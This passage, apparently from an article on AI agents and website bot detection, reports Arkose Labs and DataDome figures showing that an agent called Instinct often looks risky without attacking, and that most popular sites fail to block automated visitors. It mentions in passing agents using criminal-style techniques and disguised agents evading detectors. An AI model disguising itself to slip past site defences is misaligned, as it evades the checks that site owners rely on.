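Arkose Labs, which also sells protection, provides a clearer sign of how many honest users a strict website might lose. A consumer agent called Instinct uses techniques commonly associated with criminals, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk. Lagonsin reports that Arkose linked none of them to an attack. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, but a website that blocked every session above low risk would apparently have turned away almost all of Instinct's customers.

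Cloudflare argues that websites bear nearly all the costs of the problems agents cause. Many websites spend little on detection. DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome profits when websites worry about bots, but if the figure is roughly right, most popular websites have no working detector for a disguised agent to evade.
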